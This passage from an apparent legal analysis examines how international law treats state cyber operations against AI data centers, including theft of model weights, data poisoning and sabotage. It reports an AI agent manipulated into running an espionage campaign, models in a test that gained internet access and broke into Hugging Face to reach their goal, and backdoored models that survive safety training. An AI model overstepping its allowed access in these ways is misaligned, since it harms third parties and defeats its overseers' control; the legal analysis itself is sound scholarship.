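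If State B takes countermeasures against State A but State C was the attacker, the countermeasures are wrongful even if State B made the mistake in good faith. A false accusation without countermeasures may damage State B's reputation without breaking any rule. When the evidence is weak, State B can therefore limit its legal risk by choosing retorsion instead of countermeasures.

### Operations run by AI agents

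An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had tricked its coding agent, Claude Code, into running most of an espionage campaign. The campaign's targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) states that the agent found weaknesses, collected passwords and extracted data with minimal human supervision. Anthropic assessed that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. This is a company's technical attribution, and the term "state-sponsored" leaves open the legal question of whether the group was an organ of the state, followed its instructions or merely received its help.

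Governments are also adopting these tools openly. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that the United States promised in its March 2026 cyber strategy to adopt AI agents for both network defense and disruption.

AI agents make the facts harder to establish. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that when AI does more of the work, the people behind an attack leave fewer clues. Attackers who use the same tools look alike, and an AI can imitate another group's style. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) adds that the owner of an attacked system may have a record of the agent's requests but cannot see whose account is directing it. Other clues remain, including motive, payments, the destination of stolen data and the servers that send the agent its orders. The company that runs a commercial AI service may hold the best evidence if the attackers used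 one, but there is no such company if they ran a freely available model on their own computers.

Some writers also see a gap in the law. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) describes a structural "accountability vacuum" for operations that an AI initiates. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* argues that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all depend on identifiable human intent. This goes too far for attribution to a state, because the articles on state responsibility contain no general requirement of intent. Intent matters only if the rule at issue requires it.

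The better view, from Malik and colleagues, is that if a military cyber command launches an agent, the operation is the command's conduct under Article 4, even if software chose the individual steps. They reject the more common approach, which applies the "effective control" test under Article 8 to the agent. That test is for people outside the state, and applying it to a state's own tools would make responsibility harder to prove for no good reason. Article 8 does become relevant if a private contractor launches the agent.

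Malik and colleagues do find a gap in the criminal liability of individual commanders. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the *Blaškić* case that a superior could be convicted only if he had information that put him on notice of crimes, and that knowing of some risk was not enough. An agent that works at machine speed may give its commander no such warning. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court also covers commanders who should have known of the crimes. A state can be responsible whether or not a court could convict one of its officers.

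State A's responsibility is less clear for harm it did not expect. Suppose its cyber command sends an AI agent to copy the model weights, and the agent, when blocked, interferes with the cooling and ruins 20,000 chips. State A could not defend itself by showing that it had ordered only a theft. It is responsible for what its officers do even when they exceed their orders, and it would be odd if using software instead reduced that responsibility.

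State A could still argue that the damage was too remote. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) separates factual causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the state's conduct, from legal causation, meaning that the link was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. The ruined chips would easily meet the factual test. Whether the harm was foreseeable probably depends on how specifically a court describes it. State A may not have foreseen the failure of that cooling system, but it knew that the agent it was sending into the data center could alter machines there. State A could more easily dispute responsibility for losses at a bank in another country that rented computing from the data center.

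Governments now know that an AI agent may go well beyond its assigned target, so surprise is a less convincing excuse for a government that launches one. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in a cybersecurity test had gained internet access and broken into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI developers, to achieve the goal of the test. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing in that account makes the break-in an act of the United States.

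Experts disagree about how much of this is new. At the November 2025 workshop that the Lieber Institute describes, some participants said that AI changes cyber operations in degree but not in kind. Others thought the technology was moving too fast for settled conclusions. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* finds no new core legal issues but a greater risk of unintended effects, and therefore of violations. That seems right for attribution, because AI agents complicate the evidence much more than the legal rules.

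### Due diligence when attribution fails

If State B cannot prove who attacked, or if the attack came through another country, it may have a claim against the state whose territory the attackers used. The basis is again *Corfu Channel*, which arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946 and sailors died. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court said that every state must not knowingly let its territory be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

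The Tallinn Manual applies this duty, which lawyers call due diligence, to cyber operations in two rules. Rule 6 covers operations from a state's territory, or from computers under its government's control, that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences for it. Rule 7 requires the territorial state to take all feasible measures to end them. The manual does not require states to monitor networks or prevent attacks in general.

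In CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a collection of national positions, the states that support due diligence broadly agree on its main conditions. The harm must be serious, though the Netherlands and the Czech Republic say that it need not be physical. A 10-day outage or the loss of 60 days of training could therefore qualify. The attacker can be a state or a private group and, Norway adds, can act from inside the country or use its computers from abroad. Due diligence therefore applies even when the attacker is an AI agent whose owner nobody can identify, because it depends on what the territorial state knew rather than what the attacker intended.

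Supporters disagree more about knowledge, though most accept that it is enough that the state should have known of the attack. Norway would more readily conclude that a state should have known if the attackers used well-known, easily detected malware than if they used something sophisticated and new. New Zealand doubts that the duty exists, but says that if it does, it should require actual knowledge. The court said in *Corfu Channel* that control over territory does not by itself prove knowledge. A detailed notice from the victim removes most of the doubt about whether the state knew.

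What is feasible depends on the state's means. The African Union stresses that developing countries may lack money and expertise. Austria measures a state against what one could reasonably expect of an average government, and requires it to have a minimum of technical capacity. The duty is one of conduct, so a state that makes a reasonable effort and fails has not broken it.

### Which states say the duty is not binding

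The voluntary version of the duty, norm 13(c) of the eleven UN norms of 2015, is that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by cyber means. UN experts explained in 2021 that a state should take reasonable steps within its capacity to end such activity. The dispute is about whether the law already requires this.

The African Union, Japan, Australia and many European states, including France and Germany, treat it as an obligation. China's 2021 text is also in mandatory terms and unusually broad, since it covers activities that undermine another state's "national security or interests" and not only its rights. On the other side, according to CCDCOE, are the following:

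- The United Kingdom argues that states would not have called this a non-binding norm if enough practice existed to establish a specific rule for cyberspace.
- The United States has not found the practice and legal conviction that a customary rule requires.
- Israel says that technical teams in different countries help one another voluntarily, not because they believe the law requires it. It also warns against borrowing from environmental law, since a government can oversee a polluting power plant far more easily than the mostly private internet.
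- New Zealand is not yet convinced that a duty specific to cyberspace has emerged.

Canada is still studying the question. It points out that UN agreement on a voluntary norm does not rule out a binding duty with the same content.

The disagreement is largely about whether a general rule needs fresh proof for each new technology. Britain, which won the *Corfu Channel* case, looks for practice specific to cyberspace. Supporters of applying the general rule reply that the court spoke of territory in general, which includes the computers on it. Coco and de Souza Dias's *'Cyber Due Diligence'* criticizes the assumption that either a special cyber rule exists or states have no duty to be diligent. It describes a patchwork of existing protective duties that cover harmful operations starting in or passing through a state. This approach is more persuasive because governments accept that the ban on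 force covers cyber operations without asking for a separate custom. But State B cannot assume that a British or American official would agree.

States disagree less in practice than in law about what a state must do about harmful activity from its territory. The United States does not accept a general legal duty to address such activity, but it says that a state notified of it "must take reasonable steps" to address it. Prompt, detailed notice therefore strengthens State B's case both with states that accept a legal duty and with those that don't.

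### Whether the climate opinion changes this

The International Court of Justice revived the argument on July 23, 2025, with an advisory opinion on climate change. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) reports that the court unanimously affirmed a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. The court called the standard of due diligence for the climate stringent. States must have effective laws and enforcement, supervise private companies and act on plausible signs of risk.

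In the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026), law professor Eric Talbot Jensen considers what would happen if courts applied the opinion's standard to computer networks. Governments would have to monitor networks and try to prevent attacks, a duty the Tallinn experts deliberately left out. Jensen sees no current cause for alarm, because the opinion is not binding and the court confined it to the environment, but he expects some states to borrow its reasoning.

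Costa Rica is well placed to do so because its 2023 position already treats non-physical damage caused through computers as covered by the duty to prevent serious cross-border harm. The opinion also weakens Israel's argument that the private character of cyberspace sets it apart from environmental law, since the court said that due diligence is particularly relevant where private parties carry out most of the activity. But the opinion makes no finding about state practice in cyberspace, which Britain, the United States and Israel say is missing. State B can therefore cite the opinion as support but should not make it the basis of its claim.

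### What State D must do in the worked case

Suppose State A rents computers from a hosting company in State D and uses them to cause the 10-day outage, with the computers disrupting the site the whole time. State D does not know about the operation. It has no duty to monitor every customer of its hosting companies, so it has broken no obligation when the outage begins.

At the start of the third day, State B notifies State D. A useful notice gives the addresses of the computers and the times of the activity, includes some of the technical evidence, describes the harm so far, and asks for specific action. State B does not have to prove that State A is behind the operation. The Netherlands says it could ask another country to shut down the servers used in such an attack whether or not a state is responsible.

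State D now has to check the notice and, if it is credible, use its legal powers to have the hosting company suspend the accounts. If possible, it should choose a measure that spares other customers, since a hospital may rent space on the same machines. Austria would require it to at least inform State B of the activity. Switzerland also expects help with tracing the incident, while Italy says states should share relevant information but have no general obligation to do so.

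No position in CCDCOE's collection sets a deadline in hours or days. State D breaches its duty if it has had a reasonable time to check the notice and could have acted, but has not. If it could have suspended the accounts by the end of the third day, its breach begins about then. The remaining seven days of the outage cost 7 × $4.8 million = $33.6 million in chip time, the most State B could plausibly link to State D's failure. State D is responsible for its own inaction but not for State A's operation, unless it knowingly helped.

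If State D cuts off the computers without replying, it has done what most supporters of the duty require, though Austria could still object to the silence. If it acts promptly and State A moves to other machines, State D has not broken its duty, but it has to act again once it knows about the new ones. If it refuses even to investigate a credible notice, it breaks the duty, as in an example in Austria's position.

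The duty is less useful against operations that end quickly. If State A erased the training in one night, State D can no longer stop the attack, and State B can ask only for records and for action against further attacks. An earlier warning to State D would have helped under Ireland's view that a state aware of an identifiable risk must take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. After a theft, the copied weights might still be on the rented computers, where State D could freeze them. But State D has a duty to do so only if the copying violated State B's rights, which many governments would deny.

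If State D breaks its duty, State B may take countermeasures against it for that failure, but the breach alone does not entitle State B to use force on State D's territory.

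## Test for a breach of sovereignty or the ban on intervention

Besides attributing the operation to State A, State B must show that State A broke an obligation. For an operation short of force, the main candidates are the duty to respect another state's sovereignty and the ban on intervention. Governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule in its own right, and those that accept it as one disagree about how much an intruder must do to break it. State B needs to determine whether there was a breach before it plans a response, because only a breach entitles it to countermeasures.

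The UN working group did not settle whether sovereignty is a binding rule. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) report in *International law* that all members accepted that sovereignty applies to states' use of computer networks, and that an operation below the level of force may still be contrary to it. Brazil, France, Japan, Singapore, South Africa and others also called sovereignty a binding rule whose violation is an internationally wrongful act. Israel and others urged caution about using the group's reports to resolve that debate, and the proposal did not win consensus. An adviser therefore has to work from the positions of individual states, starting with those of State A and State B.

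### States that treat access itself as a breach

The African Union has the strictest position. According to CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, a state acts unlawfully whenever it gains unauthorized access to computer infrastructure on another state's territory, and no minimum level of harm is required. The union argues that a harm threshold would in practice favor the most technically capable states. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) defends this "pure" view of sovereignty against the "relative" view, which requires harm.

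Lawyers usually put France in the same group. The French defense ministry's 2019 paper, reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*, states that any cyberattack by another state on French systems breaches French sovereignty, as do any effects that a state produces on French territory by digital means. Roguski (2019), in *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace*, notes that France's definition of a cyberattack includes harm to the confidentiality of data. Under that definition, copying model weights would be a breach. But the ministry also says that espionage is not illegal in itself and leaves its legality out of the analysis, an omission that Roguski finds disappointing.

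French practice does not resolve the doubt about theft. When the French Foreign Ministry accused Russia of cyber espionage, it called the operations contrary to the UN framework for responsible state behavior, which combines binding law with voluntary norms. State B can therefore cite France with confidence on corruption, outage, erasure and destruction, but only with caution on theft.

China's 2021 paper on sovereignty, like the African Union's, bars states from accessing another state's computer infrastructure without permission. It also bars espionage by computer, including the theft of important data. It gives as an example of a breach the unauthorized penetration of another state's networks, "causing disruption or damage of relevant infrastructure", but the English wording leaves unclear whether disruption or damage is a condition for a breach or a separate example of one. China adds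 that applying the principle to particular facts may require "contextualization". Even so, if the United States sabotaged a Chinese data center, a scenario in the CNAS report, China could point to a published text that forbids the break-in itself.

Russia's position is less clear, because neither its doctrine nor its campaign for a new treaty shows how serious an intrusion it thinks current law forbids. Kurosaki (2026) notes in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that Russia promises in its doctrine to protect its "information sovereignty". At the UN, however, Russia argued that existing law does not apply automatically to computer networks and that states need a new treaty, according to Gronke and Steinbrecher.

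### States that require harm

The Tallinn Manual's experts accepted the sovereignty rule, Rule 4, unanimously. Most of the dispute is about the commentary, which explains what a breach consists of. CCDCOE's *Scenario 23*, a model analysis of an attack on a hospital that does vaccine research, sets out the tests. An operation from abroad breaches sovereignty if it does one of the following in the victim state:

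- It causes physical damage or injury.
- It makes computer infrastructure lose its functionality.
- It interferes with data or services that the government needs for inherently governmental functions, such as holding elections.
- It usurps such a function, for example when foreign police search a server without the local state's consent.

The experts could not agree on how much functionality a system has to lose. Some proposed that the owner must have to reinstall the operating system or other software, but others did not accept this. Schmitt writes in Just Security's *France's Major Statement on International Law and Cyber* that they did agree on a "relatively permanent" loss. The experts reached no common view on operations that cause neither physical consequences nor a loss of functionality, such as some that affect only data. The most valuable losses at an AI data center can come from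 operations of this kind.

Canada, Germany and the Netherlands have expressly endorsed the manual's approach. The Czech Republic, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland follow it to some extent. These governments have more protection than Britain and more freedom to operate abroad than the African Union would allow. Kurosaki gives the example of Japan, which accepts the rule with a harm threshold and now relies on that threshold for a defense program that allows it to enter foreign systems and neutralize threats.

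The tests for governmental functions will rarely help State B, because training commercial models is a business activity. They could matter if State B's tax office used the site. Austria has extended the idea to data embassies. It holds that destroying government data in one may violate the sovereignty of both the host state and the state that owns the data. Just Security's *Austria's Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law* calls Austria the first state to take this position. Estonia could cite Austria's position if an attacker erased the registers in its data embassy in Luxembourg.

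### The British and American positions

Britain accepts sovereignty only as a general principle. Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, rejected a rule of territorial sovereignty in a 2018 speech that Roguski quotes, saying "there is no such rule" in current international law. Britain repeated this position in 2021 and 2022. Kurosaki connects it to the work of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Such a rule could make GCHQ's secret intrusions into foreign networks unlawful.

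The United States has not gone so far. Its 2021 submission to the UN says that a cyber operation in another state's territory without consent could violate international law "in certain circumstances", even below the thresholds of force and intervention, but it does not name sovereignty as the rule broken. It also rejects the African Union's test by saying that remote operations on foreign computers are not unlawful in themselves. If State B is the United States, its lawyers can call a destructive operation unlawful without contradicting their government, but they would have much more trouble saying the same of a silent intrusion.

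Two American lawyers, Gary Corn and Taylor, make the fullest argument for the British view in *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* (2017). Corn was then the senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, although the article gives personal views. Corn and Taylor start from the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which an international court said that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. They then argue that states apply sovereignty differently in each domain. An aircraft may not enter foreign airspace without consent, a ship may often cross foreign territorial waters, and a satellite may pass over any country. They infer that states have no universal rule to carry over to computer networks and will have to make one.

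*Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues, by contrast, that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty without causing harm. An unauthorized flight over a country violates its sovereignty even if the plane damages nothing, so the paper concludes that the general rule does not require harm. It adds that general rules apply to new technology until states change them.

The comparison with aircraft and ships supports a sovereignty rule more than Corn and Taylor accept. Ships may cross territorial waters because states agreed on a right of passage, and orbit is not any state's territory. A data center stands on land, which foreign officials may not enter by default. But the comparison does not show that sending commands from abroad is the same as entering. Corn and Taylor also point out that the International Court of Justice judgments usually cited for the rule involved troops,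 warships or control of territory. No court has decided whether a remote intrusion that breaks nothing breaches sovereignty.

### Espionage and the theft of model weights

The usual view is that international law does not prohibit peacetime espionage as such. Almost every state punishes foreign spies under its own law while sending spies abroad, and governments have generally responded to foreign spying with expulsions and prosecutions instead of legal claims against the sending state. The Tallinn Manual adopts this view but adds that the method of spying may be unlawful. If State A's intruders disabled the cooling system while looking for the model weights, most of the Manual's experts would not accept spying as an excuse for the damage. A minority thought that some otherwise illegal acts are lawful when done for espionage.

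In CCDCOE's hospital scenario, which is close to the theft variant, a foreign intelligence service copies eight months of vaccine research and leaves the original intact. The analysis finds that this probably does not breach sovereignty, because it causes no damage and does not stop the government from managing the pandemic. The answer might change if the intrusion had forced the hospital to restart its clinical trial. Under the same test, copying a private company's model weights would be even less likely to count as a breach, because the scenario involved a state hospital in a health emergency.

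The fact that the secrets are commercial does not help State B either. In 2015 the G20 countries declared that no state should steal intellectual property by computer to give its companies a competitive advantage, and the United States and China made a similar commitment to each other. CCDCOE concludes that no ban in customary law has followed. The G20 wording also would not cover theft for military purposes, and a state that stole a rival's most advanced model would probably have both military and commercial purposes.

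Austria challenged the usual view in April 2024 by stating that cyber espionage, "including industrial cyber espionage against corporations", may violate the sovereignty of the state where it takes place (CCDCOE, *National position of Austria (2024)*). As an example of a violation, Austria describes an intrusion that forces a foreign ministry to shut down its whole system and set up a temporary one while engineers clean the original.

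Kurosaki reads Austria's position as covering a chip manufacturer and asks why AI training infrastructure should be different. The chip manufacturer example comes from Just Security's commentary, and Austria itself mentions only corporations. Austria also says only that industrial espionage "may" breach sovereignty, without explaining when it does. The ministry example suggests one answer, that the cost of removing the intruder counts as an effect of the intrusion. If State B's company had to stop the whole site for two days to clean it after the theft, the lost chip time would be 2 × $4.8 million = $9.6 million. State B could then argue that the theft had caused a loss of functionality. State A would reply that the company chose to shut down, which is a stronger argument if the company could have cleaned the system while it was running.

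The African Union's challenge is broader. Its paragraph on unauthorized access does not mention espionage, but spying on a computer nearly always requires such access, so the rule would make most cyber espionage unlawful. Brazil similarly says that intercepting telecommunications violates sovereignty whether or not it amounts to intervention, according to CCDCOE's collection of national positions. Costa Rica accepts that espionage may breach sovereignty in some circumstances, because malware planted to gather data remains a threat to the system. Canada, New Zealand and the United States have taken the opposite position, according to Just Security. Most national positions do not address the question.

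State B can therefore call the theft of model weights a breach, but many governments would probably disagree. Its best argument would combine Austria's position with evidence that the intrusion disrupted the site.

State D may also have a claim. If State A hijacked computers in State D, the African Union would treat that access as a separate breach of State D's sovereignty. If State A rented the computers, it had the owner's permission. Austria says that data merely passing through a country's networks, without impairing them, does not violate that country's sovereignty.

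### Data poisoning

Corruption is harder to classify than theft because a poisoned model may appear to work. Kurosaki cites research showing that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major AI models for as little as $60. Other researchers found that a model with a hidden flaw can behave normally until a trigger appears, and that standard safety training may fail to remove the flaw.

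Under the harm-based test, State B has to say when the model lost its functionality. Every machine in the building still works on the day State A alters the data, but months later the model misbehaves and the company withdraws it. State B can argue that the model was defective from the start, as a car is defective if someone else can disable its brakes. Kurosaki accepts that this is arguable but thinks nobody can demonstrate the impairment until its effects appear.

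That is too pessimistic, since a comparison with a clean copy may prove the defect before anyone suffers harm, provided the company suspects something.

Another legal difficulty is that corruption may affect only data, and the Tallinn experts did not agree about such operations. State B's best reply relies on a standard that some of the experts proposed, under which having to reinstall software is enough to show a loss of functionality. Having to retrain a model should then be enough too, since retraining also restores a working system, but at much greater cost. Retraining for 30 days on the whole site would use chip time worth 30 × $4.8 million = $144 million. Once the company has withdrawn the model, most states that require harm could reasonably find a breach.

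Kurosaki prefers the access test because it makes the intrusion itself a violation, and the victim may never be able to prove any effects. The test works if State A broke into the data center, but developers also copy training material from the public web, where the datasets in the $60 research were collected. State A could plant false material on websites it controlled and wait for the company to download it, without ever entering a computer in State B. As worded, the African Union's rule on unauthorized access would not cover this, but France's would, because it also covers any effects that a state produces on French territory by digital means.

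The same problem arises if State A causes the outage by flooding the site with traffic from outside. The African Union could probably still find a breach, because under its text an operation may violate a third state's sovereignty by impairing systems there, and it would be strange to protect a third state better than the target state.

### The two elements of intervention

If the sovereignty claim fails, or if State B is Britain, the next question is whether State A intervened in State B's affairs. In its Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that prohibited intervention has two elements. The intervening state must use coercion, which the court called the "very essence" of prohibited intervention, and the coercion must bear on a matter that the victim state may decide freely, such as its political, economic, social and cultural system or its foreign policy.

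Rule 66 of the Tallinn Manual applies this ban to cyber operations. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, an intelligence service shuts off power to tens of thousands of homes in a neighboring state, which it has accused of mistreating an ethnic minority. The operation was an intervention if its purpose was to make the government change its treatment of the minority, even if the government refused. Without such a purpose, the blackout might not be an intervention. The adviser therefore needs evidence of State A's purpose, such as demands, threats or a link to negotiations under way at the time.

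States describe coercion differently. Austria asks whether one state seeks to force another to act, or refrain from acting, against its will. The African Union sets a lower bar. It defines coercion as a policy designed to restrain a state's will, even if the policy does not take away all freedom of choice. France says that interference which harms or may harm its political, economic, social or cultural system may be an intervention, and its paper does not mention coercion. Schmitt presumes that France would still require coercion, because its text closely follows the Nicaragua judgment.

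Britain has the greatest need for a broad reading of the ban on intervention, because it relies on that ban to cover operations that other states would treat as breaches of sovereignty. In a 2022 speech, Suella Braverman, then attorney general, described coercion as depriving a state of its freedom of control over matters it may decide freely. A victim could meet that test without showing that the attacker had made a demand. Braverman's examples included operations that disrupt essential medical care, energy supplies, the financial system or elections. On this reading, secretly disabling a country's payment system could be an intervention because the government can no longer run its economy as it chooses.

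### Whether slowing a private company's project coerces its state

A government may freely decide whether to develop advanced AI, how much to spend on it and how fast to go, unless it has agreed otherwise by treaty. A company's training schedule is not a government decision, so sabotaging the company is an intervention only if State A uses the sabotage to control what the government does.

Suppose State A secretly corrupts the model so that its own companies finish first. State B keeps the same policy and choices, and does not know that anyone is pressuring it. This is not coercion under Austria's test. It is probably not coercion under the British test either, because delaying one commercial product does not take away State B's government's control of its economy.

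The answer changes if State A announces that it will repeat the 10-day outage until State B limits the size of training runs. State A is then trying to dictate State B's AI policy, and the private ownership of the site is no defense. This is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which relies on rivals knowing that the sabotage will continue until they stop. The more clearly a state communicates that threat, the easier it is to prove coercion.

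The case is closest when State B's government has funded the site and chosen it to build models for its armed forces. Erasing 60 days of training then takes away the means of carrying out a national policy. Under the British definition, State B could argue that it had lost control of a matter reserved to it. Under a stricter definition, State A would answer that State B was still free to continue and only had to pay more. State B has the better argument if the sabotage makes the policy impossible for a significant time, and a weaker one if the developers can resume from a checkpoint the next day.

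State C may also have a claim under the ban on intervention that it lacks under sovereignty, because the ban protects a state's decisions wherever the attacker applies the pressure. If State A attacks the company's site in State B to make State C abandon its AI program, it is coercing State C. The United States could be in State C's position if an American developer trains its models in the Gulf.

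### The five variants under each test

The table applies the tests to the worked case, assuming that State A broke into the data center's systems, made no demand and did not disrupt any government or essential public service.

| Variant | Access test (African Union, France) | Harm test (Tallinn Manual, many Western states) | Intervention only (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Breach for the African Union; France leaves espionage open | Probably no breach, unless the intrusion also disrupts the site | No breach |
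| Corruption | Breach from the moment of entry | Disputed while the model seems to work; probable breach once the company must withdraw it | Probably no breach |
| Outage | Breach | Probable breach, though some would object that the effects were temporary | Probably no breach |
| Erasure | Breach | Probable breach, though the Tallinn experts disagreed about losses of data alone | Probably no breach, but arguable if the project was national policy |
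| Destruction | Breach | Breach | Arguable as intervention; the ban on force is the better claim |

The camps disagree most about theft and corruption. An outage that stops a whole site for 10 days seems to be a loss of functionality in any ordinary sense. The objection comes from cases like the blackout in CCDCOE's scenario, where the analysis says it is controversial whether a fully reversible loss of power breaches sovereignty. State B's claim is stronger if its engineers had to reinstall software or replace parts to end the outage.

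Erasure is a less clear case than its $288 million cost suggests, because the chips can start a new training run at once. State B should argue that a training system that has lost all its progress has failed to perform its function. This argument is easier to make if the deleted files included a finished model that customers were using, because deleting it would have stopped the service.

State B should plead both rules wherever the facts allow. It should first check its own national position, because State A will quote any statement in it that unauthorized access is lawful if it causes no harm. State B can likewise quote State A's national position against it.

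### Corn and Jensen's case for lawful sabotage

In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, an article based on a chapter in a 2024 book, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen considered almost exactly the corruption variant from the attacker's side. They asked whether the United States could lawfully slow China's AI development by poisoning, corrupting or blocking access to its training data. They did not recommend doing so, but concluded that carefully designed operations might impede China without crossing any threshold in international law.

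Corn and Jensen argue that China's research is very unlikely to be an armed attack or a use of force against the United States, so sabotage could not be self-defense. In most cases the research is not an intervention either, so sabotage would not be a countermeasure. The operation therefore has to be lawful without either justification. They think data poisoning would probably not be a use of force. Whether it is an intervention depends on what the United States intends, where the data comes from and how valuable the data is to China's AI development. If the United States does not aim to dictate China's choices or take away a protected prerogative, they see no other rule that would prohibit the operation. They compare sabotage with espionage because, in their view, no rule prohibits either as such.

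The article's analysis of intervention is sound for a covert operation that only causes delay. Its weakness is that it tests the operation against the rules on force and intervention but not against a rule of sovereignty. The omission is consistent with Corn and Taylor's earlier argument that no such rule exists, but many governments disagree. Under the African Union's test, the operation is unlawful as soon as the intruder enters the system. Under the Tallinn Manual's test, a more effective operation is harder to defend, because sabotage impedes an AI program only by making something fail to work as intended. An operation mild enough to cause no loss of functionality might be lawful under that test, but it might not slow China much.

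The comparison with espionage is also weak. States have tolerated spying because nearly all of them do it and copying a file leaves the original usable, but they have not been as tolerant of sabotage. As an example of sabotage outside war, Corn and Jensen cite Germany's 1916 bombing of an American munitions depot at Black Tom, in New York harbor. A claims commission held Germany responsible in 1939, although under a treaty made after the First World War. Later covert operations prove little about the law if the governments behind them hid or denied them.

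Corn and Jensen's conclusion is therefore correct only if sovereignty is not a rule of international law, or if the sabotage stays below whatever threshold the rule has. A government that relied on this conclusion to justify sabotage against China would be acting on a legal view that China has rejected in writing.

### Kurosaki's case for a stricter rule

Kurosaki looks at the same gap from the victim's side. States that have resisted a strict rule on sovereignty did so to protect their own operations abroad, but they now own the AI systems that others most want to steal or corrupt. Britain has called AI computing infrastructure a critical strategic asset. The United States put export controls on advanced model weights in a rule it rescinded in May 2025. Yet if a foreign agency copied those weights, Britain would have no rule to cite, and the United States would have no clear rule to cite.

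Allied projects have the same problem. In April 2023, Britain hosted a trial in which American, British and Australian drones shared data and engineers retrained AI models during flight. Kurosaki argues that if an adversary had stolen or poisoned that training data, Britain would have had no clear basis for calling the intrusion a violation of sovereignty. Sanctions and indictments would still be available, but neither would establish a shared allied position that the intrusion broke international law.

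This part of the argument is convincing for theft. It is less complete for corruption, because Kurosaki says that poisoning falls outside the British rule on intervention, which is true only of some targets, such as a commercial chatbot. If State A poisoned a model that State B's tax authority used to assess companies, State B's government could lose control over how it raises revenue, which is close to Braverman's examples. States that use a harm-based test also have a fair argument once a poisoned model fails.

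Kurosaki's second claim, that customary law appears to be moving toward the access test, is more doubtful. The evidence is the African Union's position, Austria's text, and the growing number of governments that describe AI and data as matters of sovereign control. Kurosaki recognizes that a majority of states cannot make custom by itself and that domestic legislation is not *opinio juris*. The Nicaragua judgment provides a good answer to the objection that many states that invoke sovereignty also hack their neighbors. Under that judgment, a breach does not weaken a customary rule if the state denies the act or excuses it, but a claim that the conduct is lawful as of right does weaken the rule.

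Canada, New Zealand and the United States say openly that espionage alone does not violate international law. When hackers took the background records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office in 2015, a former head of the CIA and NSA called it "honorable espionage work". These states have some of the most active intelligence services, so their position counts heavily when lawyers ask whether a general practice exists. Export controls show that the United States considers model weights valuable, but they do not undercut this position, because governments have always guarded their most valuable secrets without calling foreign spying on them unlawful.

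The access test is therefore gaining support, but it is not yet a customary rule that State B can rely on against every state. Britain and the United States could adopt it, but that would make much of their own intelligence work unlawful. They would give up less by accepting a harm-based rule and stating that a model is harmed as soon as corruption makes it unreliable. That would protect their AI systems against poisoning and erasure while leaving espionage lawful, including the theft of model weights.

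## Test for a use of force

The ban on force is easier for State B to rely on than sovereignty because every government that has published a position, including Britain, accepts it as binding. State A therefore cannot reply that no such rule exists. But the threshold is high. Governments agree that an operation can meet it by injuring people or physically damaging property, but they disagree about operations that do neither.

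Proving a use of force may add little to State B's options. CCDCOE's analysis of the blackout scenario notes that a victim acting alone has the same options after a use of force as after any other breach, unless the operation was grave enough to be an armed attack. It concludes that a victim that can clearly show another breach may not need to decide whether the operation was a use of force. State B has the most reason to decide this if State A denies that sovereignty is a binding rule, because the ban on force may then be the only rule that both sides accept and that fits the facts.

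### What Article 2(4) prohibits

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The ban is also customary law, and lawyers often call it peremptory, meaning that states cannot agree to set it aside. It applies between states, so the target state must first attribute the operation to another state. Force is lawful only in self-defense, with the Security Council's authorization, or with the consent of the state where it takes place.

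"Force" here means armed force. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Use of force*, which combines legal analysis with national positions, notes that the Charter's drafters expressly rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond this. Consistent with that choice, the preamble refers only to preventing the use of "armed force". Two Dutch advisory bodies wrote in 2011 that suspending trade or freezing assets can hurt a country badly, but that nobody had yet treated either as prohibited force. By the same reasoning, an embargo on AI chips would not be force even if it cost State B more than the destruction of 20,000 chips.

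The main argument for a wider reading is that the meaning of treaty terms can change. In a 2009 case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice presumed that states intend the meaning of generic terms in a long-lasting treaty to evolve. "Force" could be such a term, but states would have to support a new meaning, and the Toolkit found only limited state practice supporting one as of 2022.

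In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice applied the UN Charter to any use of force, "regardless of the weapons employed". Malicious code can therefore be a means of force, as a missile can.

Article 2(4) also covers threats of force, which matters for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the theory that rivals will deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Japan describes a threat of force as one state indicating that it will use force unless another accepts its demands. Finland says that threatening a sufficiently serious cyberattack could violate the article if the threat is "sufficiently precise and directed against another State". A scholar's general theory of deterrence does not meet that description, but a government's threat to burn out a named data center unless training stopped probably would. Threatening a short outage would not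 violate the article, because the outage would not be a use of force.

### Scale and effects

The usual test is Rule 69 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0. A cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would be a use of force. Scale means the amount of harm, and effects means the kind of harm. In practice, this means asking whether the same result would have been a use of force if the state had caused it by conventional means.

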